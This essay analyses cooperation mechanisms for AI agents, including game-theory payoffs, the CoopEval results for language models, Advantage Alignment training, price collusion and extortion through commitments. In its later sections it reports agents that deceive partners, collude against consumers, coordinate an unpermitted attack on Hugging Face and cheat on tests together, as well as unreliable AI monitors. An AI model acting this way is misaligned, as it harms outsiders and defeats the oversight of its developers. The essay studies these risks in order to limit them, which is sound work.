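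Permanent retaliation is a poor policy when agents make mistakes. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the other agent does, but it deters defection less. If A defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating, it gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3. For A to have no incentive to defect, 3 + 3d must be at least 5, so d must be at least two thirds. Tit-for-tat still protects an agent from a constant defector. It earned 9 points in the earlier ten-round example, where unconditional cooperation earned 0.

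A reputation system extends this to agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. If A defects against B, later partners who find out can refuse to cooperate with A. Suppose each later partner finds out with probability r. A then has no reason to cooperate with the partners who don't know, so it expects 5(1 − r) + r points in each later round. The system deters A only if r × d is at least one half. If d is 0.8, at least 62.5% of A's future partners have to know what it did.

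Partners may also need to know why A defected against B. If B was a habitual cheat, A may have been right to defect, and punishing A will discourage others from defecting against cheats.

A mediator can help even if A and B meet only once. Each agent can delegate its choice to the mediator, which announces in advance that it will cooperate for both if both delegate and defect for either one that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, A loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects, as A would have done anyway. Both agents have to trust the mediator to follow its rule.

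A binding contract changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay it 2.5 points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 |
| A defects | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 points has this effect, but someone has to enforce the payment, and the agents need something they can transfer.

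### Language models under four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in games played by language models. They proved that each mechanism can support cooperation among agents that care only about their own points. In the repeated settings, the agents must value future rounds enough, and reputation records must go back far enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate, because if everyone else always defects, an agent still can't do better than defect too.

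They used four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gains another $2 and the other loses $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both reach $2.
- **Public goods game:** each of three players can put a unit into a shared pool, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. A player who contributes a unit gets only half of it back.
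- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest a further $4 with another player, who quadruples all the money invested. Without seeing that decision, the second player chooses whether to share the proceeds or keep them.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and hid the names of the games. In repeated games, they told the models that each round had an 80% chance of leading to another and showed them what had happened in the last three rounds.

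Of the two reputation systems tested, one showed a partner's own past choices, and the other also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, the models wrote their own proposals, voted on them, and played under the winning proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned more. The simulation started with equal numbers of each model and ran for 1,000 steps. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

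| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection drove it out because other models exploited it.

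With mediation, repetition or contracts, selection instead made cooperation almost universal. The models that had lowered the average were mostly those that used the mechanisms badly. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 with mediation because it often failed to delegate. But the simulation changed only how many users chose each model. It didn't retrain any of them, so it can't show whether models trained to earn more under these rules would learn to cooperate or find loopholes.

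The weak results for reputation are surprising, since people often rely on it. Models defected at least 80% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they did little to reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Partners without a record appear only in the first round, so this may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation. Showing more of the past seemed to make the results slightly worse, but the gap between the two reputation systems is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

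The models were fairly good at designing institutions. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50 to 67% of the time.

Contracts produced the most cooperation but did not divide the gains equally. Gemini without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned an average of 0.56. Claude's figure is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too nice. A contract can make cooperation worthwhile for both sides and still give most of the benefit to the better negotiator.

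The biggest limitation for our purposes is that the software enforced every contract and prevented mediators from cheating. Two powerful AI systems in a crisis may have no authority above them that could do this. Repeated interaction can support cooperation without such an authority, but only if there will be a next round, which a successful surprise attack would rule out.

### Training agents to reciprocate

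Developers could instead try to build reciprocity into the agents. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, designed a method called learning tit-for-tat for agents that keep learning after deployment. Such an agent works as follows:

1. It learns a cooperative policy, which maximises an agreed measure of joint welfare. In the experiments, this was the sum of both agents' rewards.
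2. It learns a punishing policy, which makes the other agent's reward as low as possible.
3. After every 20 moves, it tests whether the other agent's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is also learning to maximise joint welfare.
4. If the behaviour fits badly, it punishes the other agent for the next 20 moves. Otherwise, it cooperates.

The test is needed because an agent can see what its partner does but not what its partner is trying to learn. An agent that is still learning also makes random moves, which can look like betrayal.

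Clifton and Riché tried the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. In both, agents using it learned to cooperate with each other. They also punished selfish learners, though this lowered their own rewards. One opponent simulated the test and acted selfishly whenever it expected to go unpunished, but in the long run it too cooperated.

The method was somewhat exploitable over shorter periods. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per move and mutual defection gave −2. Clifton and Riché calculated which agents two strategic designers would choose for 4,000 moves. The designer limited to a learning tit-for-tat agent averaged −1.23 per move, while the other, who could also choose an exploiter, averaged −1.08.

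The method assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and that their developers have agreed on a measure of welfare, which avoids the disagreements about fairness described earlier.

The punishing policy is also worrying because it learns to minimise another agent's reward, which is what a spiteful agent would want to do. This is harmless in a coin game, but a powerful system that had learned to cause as much harm as possible would be dangerous even if it was supposed to do so only briefly. Withdrawing cooperation or imposing a fixed penalty would be a safer punishment.

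More recent work applies similar ideas to language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) began with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to maximise its own reward. Several families of models became greedy in all three games tested, even when they had started out fairly cooperative and no one intended the change.

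In one of the games, two players divide coins. In each round, both are dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. The players can't see each other's hands, so they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and always give the coins to that player. Ordinary training taught the models to reveal their hands honestly and then demand all the coins anyway.

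Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training makes an action more common if it turns out better than expected for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies how well the agent has done recently by how much the action helps the other player.

Suppose an action takes 1 point from A and gives 4 to B, and the extra term has a weight of 0.5. If A's recent results have been 1 point better than expected, the action scores −1 + 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 1, so training makes it more common. If they have been 1 point worse, it scores −1 − 2 = −3, so training makes it less common. A therefore learns to help B when things have gone well between them and to stop when they haven't.

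The table gives the average points per round in the coin-dividing game.

| What the agent learned to maximise | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Its own points, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents that maximised total reward did best among themselves, but greedy agents exploited them badly. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much harder to exploit.

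Piche and colleagues also trained new agents specifically to beat a fixed opponent. Agents trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned more. Those trained against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was running with little reasoning, learned to cheat. They sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins.

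But agents trained with Advantage Alignment did not always treat others well. In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, they earned 134 points against partners that always cooperated, and those partners earned 103. The agents had learned to treat others well when others could retaliate, which would offer little protection to people or weaker AI systems that couldn't retaliate.

The training was also unreliable. Two of eight runs produced greedy agents, and when the researchers applied the same settings to a model from another family, all three runs broke down. The main experiments used a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and only two players. During training, the method also requires information about how well the other player is doing, which a company training its agent alone wouldn't have about a rival's agent.

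### When cooperation harms outsiders

Now suppose A and B are petrol stations, and "cooperating" means charging a high price. If both do so, they get 3 points each instead of 1, a combined gain of 4. Suppose drivers lose 6 as a result. The high price is then a Pareto improvement for the stations, but it leaves society as a whole 2 points worse off.

The mechanisms that support cooperation would all help two competing fuel stations keep prices high at drivers' expense. If the stations compete every day, each can punish the other for cutting its price. A contract not to undercut each other would create a cartel, and a mediator could be a pricing program that both stations use. The Traveler's Dilemma in *CoopEval* has the same problem. Tewolde and colleagues explain it as a competition between two sellers, so agents get the top score for cooperation when both charge the highest price. They warn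 that agents may cooperate in ways that disregard others, and advise caution in using their results.

Pricing algorithms probably collude already. Hammond and colleagues reported that margins rose after German petrol stations adopted such algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. If the software had simply been better at finding the most profitable price, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

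Language models could make collusion more common. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that older pricing algorithms needed costly training for each market, whereas a language model needs only a few written instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models ran companies that sold several products. Models that could remember earlier rounds divided the market by specialising in different products, even though they couldn't communicate directly. The paper also describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. These simulations show that such collusion is possible, but not how often it would occur in real markets.

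AI systems may also cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them. The research non-profit METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents OpenAI was testing coordinated, without permission, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on their tests, and that some described sacrificing themselves for the group.

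An AI system that helps other AI systems may be no safer for people. Training a system to value its partners' success could even make it less safe if those partners are usually other AI systems and nobody has taught it whose interests should come first.

### How commitments can serve extortion

Cooperation can also be unfair to one of the parties. Suppose A announces that it will defect in every round unless B gives it x points each time they both cooperate. B gets 1 point per round without an agreement and 3 − x with one. If B believes A, it is better off agreeing whenever x is below 2, so A can take nearly all the benefit of cooperation.

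Now suppose A can also commit to harming B in some other way, which would leave B with −10 points per round. B is then better off giving A anything below 13 points than refusing. If A demands 12, B ends up with −9, far worse than if it had never dealt with A.

The rules in *CoopEval* prevent the second kind of demand, because a contract can only move points between players, and each player remains free to act as it would have without one. Developers who give AI systems stronger powers of commitment would need to find equivalent limits outside a game, where a system may have many ways to hurt others.

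### Limiting the harm

One proposal is to favour abilities that help agents keep the peace more than they help them coerce others. The two examples of commitment suggest asking whether an agent that carries out its commitment would leave the other party worse off than if the two had never met. An agent that withdraws its cooperation usually wouldn't, but an extortionist would. Tools for resolving misunderstandings also look fairly safe, as do devices that let an agent prove one fact, such as its strength, without revealing its weaknesses. Tools for finding out what a particular opponent fears most look much more dangerous.

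This is a sensible way to choose what to work on first, but it won't fully separate the two kinds of ability, because the same methods can make both promises and threats believable. Developers might restrict what their own systems may commit to, but they can't control how others use a published technique.

Another answer is conditional cooperation, in which an agent cooperates only if its partner does. This protects the agent from its partner, but it doesn't protect people outside the deal unless the agent also gives weight to how the deal affects them. In the petrol example, suppose both stations' agents used learning tit-for-tat with a measure of welfare that included drivers. By that measure, two high prices would be worth 6 − 6 = 0, and two low prices would be worth 2. The agents would therefore aim for low prices and treat a price rise, rather than a price cut, as defection.

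The stations' owners have no reason to choose that measure, since each earns 3 with high prices and only 1 with low ones. Conditional cooperation can therefore help prevent collusion only if someone else, such as a regulator, requires agents to take outsiders into account. This would be easier to arrange within a single company, where the developer chooses the agents' training and wants them to put people's instructions before loyalty to one another.

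Outside monitoring could catch collusion that training misses, but price collusion shows how hard this can be. *Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion requires an agreement under US law, so companies generally break no law if their algorithms arrive at high prices without communicating. Researchers have tested for collusion by making one algorithm cut its price and seeing whether its rivals retaliate, but this test would miss algorithms that settle on high prices without any plan to punish one another. A regulator could instead carry out a statistical audit, using the data the algorithms collect to check whether they could plausibly have set their prices without colluding.

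We could also limit what agents can say to each other. That would make some collusion harder, but the companies in the 2024 experiment divided their market without communicating directly. Such limits would also make honest cooperation harder. In the coin-dividing game, the players could learn who valued the coins more only by talking.

Monitoring large numbers of agents will probably require AI systems, which may be unreliable monitors. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, because they didn't have time to read all the records themselves. They noticed no lies in its analysis but, as Mother Jones reports, were not confident they would have detected any.

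A monitor from a different developer would have less in common with the agents it watches, though this wouldn't guarantee its honesty. Investigators could also plant examples of collusion in the records and count how many the monitor reports. If it reported 60 out of 100, they would know that it fails to report a large share of even the kinds of collusion they had thought of.

METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask whether copies of a model had colluded, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. These investigations would help developers learn from failures they survive, but they can't replace preventing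 collusion that nobody could reverse.

### Uncertainty about long-run effects

The Center on Long-Term Risk has raised a more general concern about its own field, that deep uncertainty about long-run effects may undermine confidence in any intervention. Work on cooperation illustrates this problem. A method for verifying AI systems' commitments could prevent a catastrophic war between them, but it could also help an extortionist or allow AI systems to unite against people.

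Suppose we thought such a method would lower the chance of a catastrophic war by 1 percentage point, and raise the chance of AI systems taking power together by between 0.1 and 3 points. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the method could be clearly good or clearly harmful, depending on where in that range the true increase falls, which nobody knows how to estimate. More experiments with current models might narrow the range a little, but they can't show how future systems will use the method.

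A common reply is that effects we can't foresee should cancel out, because they are as likely to be good as bad. This is reasonable when we have no idea which way an effect will go, but less convincing here, because we have specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no good way to weigh them against each other.

Doing nothing and working on other problems also have unpredictable long-run effects, so we can't avoid the uncertainty by leaving AI systems as they are. But that isn't a positive reason to work on cooperation.

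We could reduce the risk of aiding collusion by preferring measures that are limited and easy to reverse. A regulator that sets rules for contracts between trading agents can repeal those rules if they turn out to help cartels, but no one can withdraw a widely published technique for making unbreakable commitments. However, easily reversed measures may have little influence on the later behavior of much more powerful systems, whose conflicts could cause suffering on the largest scale.
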